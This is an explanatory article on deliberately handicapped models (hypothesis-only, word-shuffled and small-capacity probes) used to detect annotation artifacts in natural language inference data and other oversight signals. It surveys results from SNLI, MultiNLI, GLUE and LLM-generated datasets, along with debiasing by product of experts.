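# Deliberately handicapped models as tests of what an oversight signal measures

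## What is a deliberately handicapped model, and what question does it answer?

A deliberately handicapped model, also called a probe, is a machine-learning model from which researchers withhold something its task should require. They may hide part of the input, shuffle the words, or choose a model too simple to compute much. They then train it on the task and measure its accuracy. If accuracy stays high, a system can reach those answers without the understanding that the task's designers wanted to measure. The method became prominent in 2018 through studies of natural language inference, and it applies equally to the ratings and verdicts that people now use to train and assess AI systems.

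Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. The hypothesis can follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or be left undecided by it (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. One of its premises is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Crowd workers, who are paid to do small writing jobs online, wrote three hypotheses for it. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

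A reader who can't see the premise can still make a good guess at the last label, because the word "not" suggests a contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this same item to point out that workers who need a false sentence often just negate something. These negations remain in the corpus, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the leading cues for contradiction in a model that receives only SNLI hypotheses. An artifact is a regularity like this one, which predicts the label because of how people made the data and not because of the task. Many artifacts rest on surface features, which are properties such as length, formatting or single words that a reader can identify without understanding the content.

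SNLI's labels are one instance of an oversight signal, which is any label, preference, reward, verdict or benchmark score that people use to train or assess an AI system. Four others matter for present-day systems:

- A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Example: a chatbot explains in two lines and again in a full page why the sky is blue, and an annotator marks the full page as better.
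- A reward model is a model that developers train to score responses, usually from preference pairs or correctness labels. Example: it gives the long explanation 0.9 and the short one 0.4, and further training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score.
- A judge is a language model that someone prompts to assess another model's output. Example: it receives a news article and a summary, and returns the verdict "accurate".
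- A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. Example: a thousand multiple-choice chemistry questions, on which a system's score is its share of correct choices.

People treat each of these signals as a measure of something they care about, such as helpfulness, accuracy or knowledge of chemistry. But if annotators nearly always mark the longer explanation as better, a program that only counts words can reproduce nearly all of their labels. A handicapped model's score measures how much of a signal can be reproduced in this way, without judging helpfulness or accuracy or knowing any chemistry.

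### The four handicaps

The most common handicap is missing input. Researchers delete one component of every example, such as the premise, the question that a response answers, or the image in a visual benchmark. A model given only the remaining input is called a partial-input model, or a blind model if the deleted part is the material the task is about. It cannot use the relation between the deleted part and the rest. Without the premise, for example, it can learn that the word "nobody" tends to go with contradiction, but it cannot check whether the premise mentions anybody.

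Scrambling a text's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, removes their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" can then no longer be told apart, so the model can still use vocabulary and length but not grammar or the direction of an argument.

With truncated context, the model receives only a short stretch of a longer text, such as the first fifty tokens of an answer, with the words in their original order. It can use the opening phrases and the tone, but it cannot check whether the conclusion follows from what came before.

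Unlike the other three handicaps, small capacity limits what the model can do with an example, though the model may receive all of it. For instance, a bag-of-words classifier learns one weight per word for each label and adds up the weights of the words present. It cannot distinguish "not good, but cheap" from "good, but not cheap" because they contain the same words. Its correct predictions all come from the separate contributions of single words.

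Researchers often combine these. The best-known early probe had no access to the premise and was also close to a bag of words.

### How a test runs

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose what to hide. The best candidate is something without which, by the definition of the task, nobody could know the answer. In natural language inference that is the premise.
2. Remove it from every example in the training set and in the test set, and leave the labels as they are.
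3. Train a model afresh on the reduced training set. It may start from general language training, but it must not have learned the task from complete examples.
4. Run it on the reduced test set, whose examples played no part in the training.
5. Compare its accuracy with two other figures. The first is the majority-class score, which a program earns by always giving the most common label. The second is the score of a full-input model, the ordinary model that receives everything.

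On SNLI in 2018, always guessing the most common class scored 34.3 percent. Gururangan and colleagues' handicapped classifier, which saw only the hypotheses, scored 67.0, and the best of the three full-input models they ran scored 86.5. The handicapped classifier's 32.7-point gain over guessing comes from predictive information in the hypotheses alone. The further 19.5-point gain is harder to interpret because the full-input models were also more powerful than the handicapped one.

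### Testing the data and testing the model

A retrained probe is a model trained from the start on reduced inputs, such as examples with the premise deleted. It tests what information the data contain. An input ablation skips retraining, which takes a lot of compute, and instead removes or alters part of the input to an already trained model. For example, one could delete the premise from the test examples given to a model that already performs the task. This tests which information that particular model uses.

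The retrained probe is a classifier that has only ever received hypotheses. If it beats the majority-class score on new hypotheses, the hypotheses contain information about the labels, because the classifier had no other source. This result doesn't directly support any conclusion about a full-input model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that the full-input model is a different model, which may or may not have picked up the same shortcut.

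An input ablation examines the model of interest, but it carries a confound. A model trained only on pairs of sentences now receives a single sentence, and its answer may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the lost information. This effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) set a random 90 percent of the pixels to a constant value in each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on clean pictures scored 76.68 percent on those but only 0.5 percent on the damaged ones. New networks trained on pictures with the same damage scored 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the first network had failed because it had never seen such pictures.

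Elazar and colleagues state the same point in symbols. Let an example consist of a premise x₁ and a hypothesis x₂, with label y. A retrained probe learns to predict y from x₂ alone and is tested on the same kind of input. In the naive ablation, a model learns to predict y from (x₁, x₂) but is tested on x₂ alone, a kind of input it has never seen. They therefore replace the premise instead of deleting it, giving the trained model (x₁′, x₂), where x₁′ is the premise of another randomly chosen example. The input keeps its usual form, but the correct label should nearly always be neutral because the two sentences are unrelated. They then take the examples the model first labeled entailment or contradiction and count how often the swap changes its answer. If the model uses the premise, its answer should change nearly every time.

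By this measure, models do not always rely on the shortcuts in their training data. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the majority-class score by 32 to 71 points, so shortcuts were plentiful, but full-input models trained on the same data changed their answers more than 95 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from ten genres, this advantage was smaller, at 20 to 30 points, yet full-input models changed only 47 to 82 percent of their answers, depending on the model. A high score for a retrained probe is thus a warning about the data, but it does not prove that full-input models ignore context, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A probe can also score low even when the data contain artifacts that involve both parts of the input, as Feng, Wallace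 and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

### The founding studies

Several groups came up with the hypothesis-only test at about the same time. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Besides the 67.0 percent on SNLI, it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35 percent. Two other simple classifiers gave similar results.

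To find out which words were associated with each label, they ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with it. This is the logarithm of p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)), which is zero when the word and label occur together as often as chance predicts, and rises as they occur together more often. Entailed hypotheses favoured generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", as well as the "least" of "at least". Neutral ones favoured modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "first", "favorite") and reasons beginning with "because". Contradictions favoured "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping" and "cat".

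These lists look like the result of people working fast. Given a caption about a dog on a beach, a worker can write something certainly true by changing the dog to an animal and the beach to outdoors. For something possibly true, the worker adds a motive or an adjective that the caption does not settle. For something false, the worker can write that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, or mention a cat, which contradicts the many pictures of dogs. Negation is even easier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) attributes its popularity to how little mental effort it takes, and reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

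SNLI's instructions probably helped create these patterns. They gave workers example sentences for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets "sitting on a couch". The entailed sentence contains two of the strongest entailment cues, "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one adds a purpose, as the workers often did. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the example primed the annotators.

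The 67 percent accuracy came from many small cues together, not from any single one. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appeared in at most 3.2 percent of the contradictions. Some cues were not lexical, such as length. Neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens, while 60 percent of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Their best full-input model scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The split only partly supports this, because an example without a give-away word may also be difficult for other reasons, such as an ambiguous label. The gap shrank with better models. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues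 (2020) tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from the next generation, which scored 91.7 percent on SNLI as a whole and 82.7 percent on the same hard examples.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, asked how general the problem was. They tested ten datasets of three kinds. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. In judged datasets, a procedure paired the sentences and people only labelled them. Recast datasets were converted automatically from other language tasks. The researchers used InferSent, a neural network that reads words in order, and removed the half that processes the premise. This time the model lacked only the premise, and it had the capacity of a competitive system of the day.

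| Dataset | Kind | Pairs | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
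| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |

The probe beat the majority class on six datasets. On SNLI it scored only about two points higher than fastText, so word order and a larger network added little. Liu and colleagues later ran the complete InferSent on SNLI and got 84.5 percent, which allows a fairer comparison with full input than the one above because the architecture is roughly the same. Seeing the premise added about fifteen points, while the hypothesis alone gave about thirty-five over the majority class.

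The hypothesis-only probe succeeded for different reasons on different datasets, and not all of them were faults in the data. In SNLI the reason was mostly give-away words. Poliak and colleagues measured these by the share of hypotheses containing a word w that carry a given label l, or p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w). For "Nobody" and contradiction, the share was 1.00. In FN+, whose makers had swapped words for supposed paraphrases, the clue was broken grammar. Of fifty hypotheses that the probe correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of fifty that it correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, the hypotheses include statements that experts "were sentient" and that a campaign was, which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge without a premise. The probe scored 86.6 percent on SPR, above the best published full-input result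 of 80.6. Knowledge of the world is a legitimate part of understanding language, but a dataset that rewards it in this way does not test inference from a premise.

In all four failures, the probe gave the majority label every time. These were also the four smallest datasets, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the probe may have failed because it had too few training examples, not because the hypotheses lacked cues. On SICK, ADD-1 and MPE, full-input systems did clearly better than the majority class, so those datasets held something learnable that the probe did not find in the hypotheses. DPR tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. Its hypotheses repeat the whole premise with the pronoun filled in, so a hypothesis-only model should have done well. The probe scored at chance, but so did the best full-input system, at 49.5 percent, and a probe's failure is uninformative on a dataset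 where every other system fails too.

### Inference data from language models

Much training and test data now comes from language models instead of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether such data still shows the habits of hurried crowd workers. They gave three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions SNLI's workers had received, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. They checked 300 labels from each set by hand, and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with too few of its labels. They then trained two kinds of hypothesis-only classifier: a simple one that counts words, and BERT, a pretrained network that takes word order into account.

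Labels were easier to predict from the hypotheses in every machine-written set than in the human-written one, SNLI. The word counter scored 64 percent on SNLI, 80 on Mistral's hypotheses, 85 on Llama's and 92 on GPT-4's. BERT scored 72, 86, 91 and 96, in the same order. Correct labels did not prevent this. GPT-4's labels had passed the hand check more often than SNLI's, at 94.3 percent against 92.7, but they were the easiest to predict.

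Proebsting and Poliak also tested each classifier on the hypotheses of the other writers. The BERT accuracies, in percent, were these:

| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Guessing would score about 33, so all the cues transferred to some degree. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88 on GPT-4's (top row), higher than it did on those of other humans. This suggests that GPT-4 followed the crowd workers' habits more consistently than the workers themselves did. Copying from SNLI is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-4's sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same premise and label.

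Repetition is a better explanation. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. The word "swimming" appeared in 16,281 of its training hypotheses, 92 percent of them contradictions. With equal numbers of each label, that is about a third of GPT-4's contradictions, ten times the share of any leading cue in SNLI. The prompt also affected which words gave away the label. "There" gave away entailment in GPT-4's data, "catch" gave away neutral in Llama's, and "couch" gave away contradiction in Mistral's. All three words occur in the old guideline example about the two dogs.

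*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a follow-up by the same pair, measured how few cues a classifier needs. A word-counting classifier restricted to the ten most informative words passed 60 percent accuracy on every machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. With fifty words, classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses still did better than chance on another's. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge that the comparison with people is not quite even. SNLI had a large pool of writers, who could consult advice against reusing a sentence across premises, whereas each model wrote every set of hypotheses from a single prompt with no memory of the previous set.

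These figures are for raw output, and making the data differently can lower them. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 imitate difficult examples from MultiNLI, kept the ones likely to be ambiguous to an existing model, and then had people assign the labels. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6 percent on a label-balanced version of the new dataset, compared with 49.6 percent on an equally large portion of MultiNLI. Some signal remained, but no one had written these sentences to fit a final label, which removes the main reason to use stock phrases.

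More recent work controls the text itself more strictly. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write inference items about Southeast Asian culture. Their prompt forbade contradictions by simple negation, banned hedging words from neutral hypotheses and kept the hypotheses for one premise within four words of each other in length. They also used handicapped models as a filter, regenerating any pair that a bag-of-words classifier, or a stronger model without the cultural knowledge, could label correctly. With the premise hidden, two large models scored between 21 and 29 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Chomphooyod and colleagues note that random guessing would score 33, and take the lower scores as evidence that the data are robust against simple artifacts.

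That inference treats a result about the models as a result about the data. The researchers prompted the two already trained models without the premise instead of training new ones on hypotheses alone, so the test was an input ablation. A model that can't see the premise may sensibly fall back on one answer, such as "neutral", and a model that always gives the same answer scores about 17 on this measure when the three labels are equally common. One would therefore expect a score in the twenties from a model that declines to guess, whatever cues the hypotheses contain. Another result in the same study suggests that they do contain cues. A rule that uses only length, labelling the longest hypotheses entailed and the shortest neutral, scored 39 on the standard part of the dataset and 54 on the hard part, although Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the second figure to a surplus of entailed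 items there. Training a new classifier on the hypotheses alone would show how many more cues they contain.

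## What do scrambled text and small models show that missing text does not?

A hypothesis-only classifier never sees the premise, so it cannot detect artifacts that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap. In MultiNLI, hypotheses that repeat many of the premise's words tend to be entailed, so a model can gain accuracy by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which contain the same words but do not entail each other. Tests with scrambled text or small models can show whether this shortcut raises accuracy on a dataset, because the model still receives the words of both sentences.

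### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much trained models depend on word order in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the best models had already outperformed people. They split a sentence into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and joined these in random order. With n = 1, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" With n = 3, "How can smoking" stays together and only the order of the pieces changes. For tasks with two texts, they shuffled one sentence and left the other text unchanged.

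The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three related pretrained networks that Pham and colleagues had trained on each task with normal text. For the test they kept only examples that a model had first labelled correctly, in equal numbers for each of the two labels. Accuracy therefore started at 100 percent, and guessing would give 50. They then computed a word-order sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

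Here p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the guessing score of 50. The result is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing. Each figure in the table is an average over the three models and ten random shuffles.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy, single words shuffled (%) | Accuracy, three-word pieces shuffled (%) | Sensitivity, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
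| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 56.4 | 0.99 |
| RTE | Does the text entail the sentence? | 75.7 | 85.2 | 0.49 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2 | 89.0 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9 | 89.4 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 90.6 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4 | 95.3 | 0.21 |

On CoLA, which serves as a control, the models called almost every shuffled sentence ungrammatical, so they can respond to word order when the labels depend on it. On the other five tasks, the models kept between 76 and 89 percent of their correct answers when the words in one sentence were completely shuffled. Since the models had labelled about 86 percent of the examples correctly before the shuffle, Pham and colleagues estimate that at least 65 percent of the labels in these tasks can be predicted without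 that sentence's word order.

A model can be right to give the same answer after the words are shuffled. A film review with the words "thrilling" and "performances" sounds favourable in any order. Pham and colleagues took the reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions and looked up each review's most influential word in a sentiment dictionary. When the dictionary listed the word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4 percent of the time. Models that ignore word order here are using a fair cue, but the task doesn't test whether they can follow a sentence.

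Swapping two nouns is a harder test because the result is still grammatical but often means something else. On tasks other than CoLA, the models gave the same answer after the swap for 86 to 98 percent of the examples they had originally answered correctly. One RoBERTa model classified a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo programme as answering the question of how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It gave the same answer, with almost the same confidence, when the question was how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

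Pham and colleagues traced part of the mechanism for QNLI to 15 of the network's 144 attention heads, the components that link words to one another. These 15 heads connected similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their position. Disabling them cut accuracy on the selected examples from 100 to 75.5 percent, while disabling 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0 percent. The network thus relied heavily on matching words between the two texts, a shortcut that no partial-input model could have used.

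The unfamiliar text in these input ablations may itself confuse a model, but that would lower its accuracy, so it cannot explain why accuracy stayed high. Pham and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to spot sentences with two swapped words before training it on the GLUE tasks. Its word-order sensitivity rose by half or more, but its average accuracy on normal text changed little, rising by a point on RTE and by half a point or less on three other tasks, and falling slightly on SST-2.

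### Counting the shuffles that keep the right label

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on normal MultiNLI pairs. They then made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, moving every word in both the premise and the hypothesis out of its original position. The model labeled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7 percent of the pairs, while its accuracy on the original pairs was 90.6 percent.

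"At least one" is a very lenient standard. A program that picked one of the three labels at random for each version would miss all 100 with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. It would thus score almost 100 percent, and it would need only eleven versions per pair to pass 98.7. Sinha and colleagues note themselves that the measure approaches 100 percent as the number of versions grows. Their stricter measures give a better picture, especially beside what random guessing would earn:

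| Measure on MultiNLI | RoBERTa (%) | Random guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one correct version | 98.7 | almost 100 |
| Pairs with more than a third of versions correct | 79.4 | just under 50 |
| Pairs with every version correct | just over 10 | 0 |
| Correct versions of pairs the model first got right | 70.7 | 33 |
| Correct versions of pairs the model first got wrong but sometimes got right when shuffled | 38.3 | about 33 |

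The last two rows imply that RoBERTa labelled about two thirds of all shuffled pairs correctly, which is far above chance but well below its accuracy on normal text. A strict bag-of-words model would give every shuffled version the same label as the original, so the last two rows would be 100 and 0. InferSent, the older network that Poliak and colleagues used for their hypothesis-only tests, came closer to this than RoBERTa did, with 84.2 percent in the fourth row. Some of the accuracy on shuffled text probably comes from single words in the hypothesis, such as "nobody", which suggests a contradiction wherever it appears.

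Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, and the experts scored 58 and 38 percent. RoBERTa scored 100 percent, but only because the researchers had selected pairs that it labelled correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people find such text hard, but it doesn't measure how much better the model is.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on shuffled MultiNLI pairs and tested it on normal ones. It scored 87.7 percent, about three points below the model trained on normal pairs, so it needed little word order in the training examples to learn the task. The result does not show that word order is useless for answering, because the test sentences were in normal order and RoBERTa had been pretrained on a great deal of ordered text. To test whether answering depends on word order, a retrained probe would have to receive shuffled text in both training and testing.

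Training can also easily remove insensitivity to order. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs, the share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that it labelled correctly fell from 98.4 to 32.8 percent, and accuracy on normal text did not fall. A model that gave all shuffled text the same label would score about the same, so the new model had probably learned to recognise shuffled text and stop distinguishing between the pairs. Recognising a scrambled sentence is much easier than using word order to work out what a normal one means.

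### Order that survives the shuffle

Shuffling removes less information than it seems to. In a separate experiment, Sinha and other co-authors pretrained RoBERTa models on shuffled text. The models did almost as well on GLUE as a normally pretrained one, which seemed to show that language models hardly need word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined whether these models had really learned nothing about word order.

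An activation classifier is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal states. One trained to decide which of two words came first in a normal sentence was right 80 to 82 percent of the time with the normal model, 65 to 72 percent with the model pretrained on shuffled words, and little more often than chance with a model that had no information about word positions. The model pretrained on shuffled words had therefore learned something about word order from that text.

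One source of this information was shuffling the words before splitting them into tokens. Language models split rarer words into subword tokens, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". If researchers shuffle the words before this split, the three pieces stay side by side in the right order, and a model can learn from many such words that neighbouring positions belong together. Shuffling after the split scatters the pieces and removes most of this signal.

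Even scrambled text kept some information about word order. Shuffling a short sentence often leaves two adjacent words together by chance. Short sentences also contain different words from long ones, such as "thank" in "thank you", so a sentence's length carries information about where its words are likely to appear. Ravishankar and colleagues confirmed this with artificial text made of randomly drawn words. A model learned no pattern of positions when word frequencies were the same for all sentences, but it did when they differed between short and long sentences.

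They also showed that the choice of benchmark matters. Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on GLUE, but by 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. Another of these tasks uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", and asks whom "he" refers to. Answering requires knowing who explained the theory to whom, which in English depends on word order. ReCoRD and WinoGrande, a large collection of such pronoun puzzles, showed some of the largest losses. The makers of both datasets had filtered out items that simple cues could solve.

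For models trained on normal text and tested on shuffled text, the subword leak matters less, because the test is meant to preserve whole words. Word pairs that stay together by chance still matter. Sinha and colleagues found that models labelled more shuffles correctly when more of the original pairs survived, though they still labelled 66 percent correctly when the fewest survived. A model with good knowledge of language can also partly rebuild a sentence from words such as "dog", "bone", "ate", "the" and "a", which have one likely arrangement, and no shuffle can prevent this. High accuracy on scrambled text therefore proves that the model did not need the original order as an input, but does not show whether it reconstructs some of that order.

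A test of much newer models shows that splitting first creates a different problem. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models write out their work on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They then scrambled each model's reasoning, gave it back to that model, and made the model answer immediately.

| Model | Original reasoning (%) | Words shuffled (%) | Subword tokens shuffled (%) | No reasoning (%) |
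|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 16.3 | 0.0 |

Shuffling subword tokens breaks up words as well as changing their order, so the collapse in the fourth column is not evidence that order matters. A clean test would remove all word order and keep all the vocabulary, and neither procedure quite does that.

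The shuffled text came from reasoning that had already taken place, and it usually contained the final answer, so the high scores in the third column don't show that these models reason without order either. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS's unshuffled reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 73.3 percent. Order was also essential on competitive programming problems, because shuffled text can still contain a numerical answer but not a working program. Shuffling the words on those problems lowered OLMo's score from 55.9 percent to 0.3, below the 7.6 it scored with no reasoning.

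### Why weak models find the shortcuts

Researchers use weak models, which are small or briefly trained, because models tend to learn easy patterns first. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, giving each digit its own colour in 99 percent of the training images. A network trained to name the digits scored 50.3 percent on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4 percent for the same kind of network trained on images without the colour pattern.

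They then reversed the task and asked for the colour, with the digit as the possible shortcut. Accuracy was 99.97 percent, compared with 100 percent without the pattern. Colour and digit were equally correlated in both cases, but only the colour, which is easier to learn, displaced the intended feature. The course of training fits this explanation. When colour was the shortcut, the network's error on images that fitted the pattern quickly fell to almost zero, while its error on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. A network stopped early would therefore have learned mainly the colours.

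The experiment used images with a planted shortcut, so it does not show which regularities in real text are the easy ones. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, studied this question through a weak model's errors. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on complete MultiNLI pairs. It scored 67 percent, while BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, scored 84 percent. They then sorted by hand 1,000 training examples on which the small model was confident and wrong.

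In 46 percent of these errors, the model predicted contradiction, and nearly all of those hypotheses contained a negation. For example, one premise says that Jon stood in silence, and the model predicted that this contradicts the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything," which actually follows from it. In another 51 percent, the model predicted entailment, and in most of these cases the premise and hypothesis shared five or more words. Together, these two known shortcuts, negation and word overlap, matched 86 percent of the errors.

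Hiding the premise would have exposed the negation artifact but not word overlap. The small model therefore revealed an artifact that the hypothesis-only test misses, without anyone having to specify it in advance. The sorting is less conclusive about how much of the model's 67 percent came from shortcuts, because confident errors are the cases in which a shortcut would fail, so they overrepresent shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues also sorted by two artifacts they already knew, and gave no figure for how often negation or overlap occurs in the examples the model got right. They did also notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction.

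### Using a weak model to correct a stronger one

If a weak model mostly learns shortcuts, its errors can teach a larger model to avoid them. The usual method is a product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each label. Sanh and colleagues first trained TinyBERT and froze it. They then trained BERT-base on the combined score

eⱼ = wⱼ + mⱼ

where wⱼ is the weak model's score for label j and mⱼ is the main model's. The scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. After rescaling so that the labels sum to one, the combination gives

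p(j) ∝ p_weak(j) × p_main(j)

Training compares this combined prediction with the correct label but updates only the main model. At test time, the researchers use the main model without the weak one.

The effect is easiest to see with two labels. Let m and w be the main and weak models' scores in favour of the correct label. Training pushes m upwards with strength 1 − σ(m + w), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the main model is undecided (m = 0), this strength is 0.5 when the weak model is also undecided (w = 0), as in ordinary training. It falls to 0.05 when the weak model is confidently right (w = 3), because the combined prediction is already good, and rises to 0.95 when the weak model is confidently wrong (w = −3). The main model therefore learns little from contradictions that contain "nobody", which the weak model gets right, and a great deal from entailed sentences that contain it, which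 the weak model gets wrong.

Sanh and colleagues tested the result on ordinary MultiNLI; on its "hard" test set, which leaves out the examples a hypothesis-only classifier guessed correctly; and on HANS, where every pair has high word overlap but only half are entailed. In the table, the mixed version adds some ordinary training to the product of experts.

| Model | MultiNLI (%) | MultiNLI hard (%) | HANS, entailed (%) | HANS, not entailed (%) |
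|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT (weak) | 66.9 | 46.7 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.0 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 76.5 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| BERT-base, mixed | 83.3 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

TinyBERT called nearly every HANS pair entailed, which confirms that it relies on overlap. The correction more than doubled BERT-base's accuracy on the pairs that were not entailed but lowered its accuracy on the entailed pairs by 17 points. Average accuracy over the two halves rose from about 62 to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the apparent gain comes from the model answering "entailment" less often. On the hard test set, the correction alone didn't help, and the mixed version gained less than a point. The method clearly changed what the model relied on, but the model's understanding of sentences improved much less than the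 30-point gain in the last column suggests.

The weak model also has to be weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a network of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97 percent on HANS pairs that were not entailed, 3 percent on pairs that were entailed, and 28 percent on ordinary MultiNLI, which is below chance. The larger network had learned too much of the real task, and the main model learned to avoid that too.

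Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) ran into the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* when they trained a low-capacity model alone, froze it and used it to correct a larger one. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. They think this was probably because their low-capacity models had learned far more than the bias. These models had at most half the parameters of the larger ones, and the researchers had chosen them because they performed well when trained alone. TinyBERT had about a twenty-seventh of BERT-base's parameters, which may explain why freezing it worked.

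Deleting the premise guarantees that a classifier of any size can't compare it with the hypothesis. A small model that sees both sentences may still be able to compare them, so its accuracy mixes shortcuts with real competence in unknown proportions. Some simple patterns are also legitimate. For example, a good system should know that a question beginning "How many" calls for a number.

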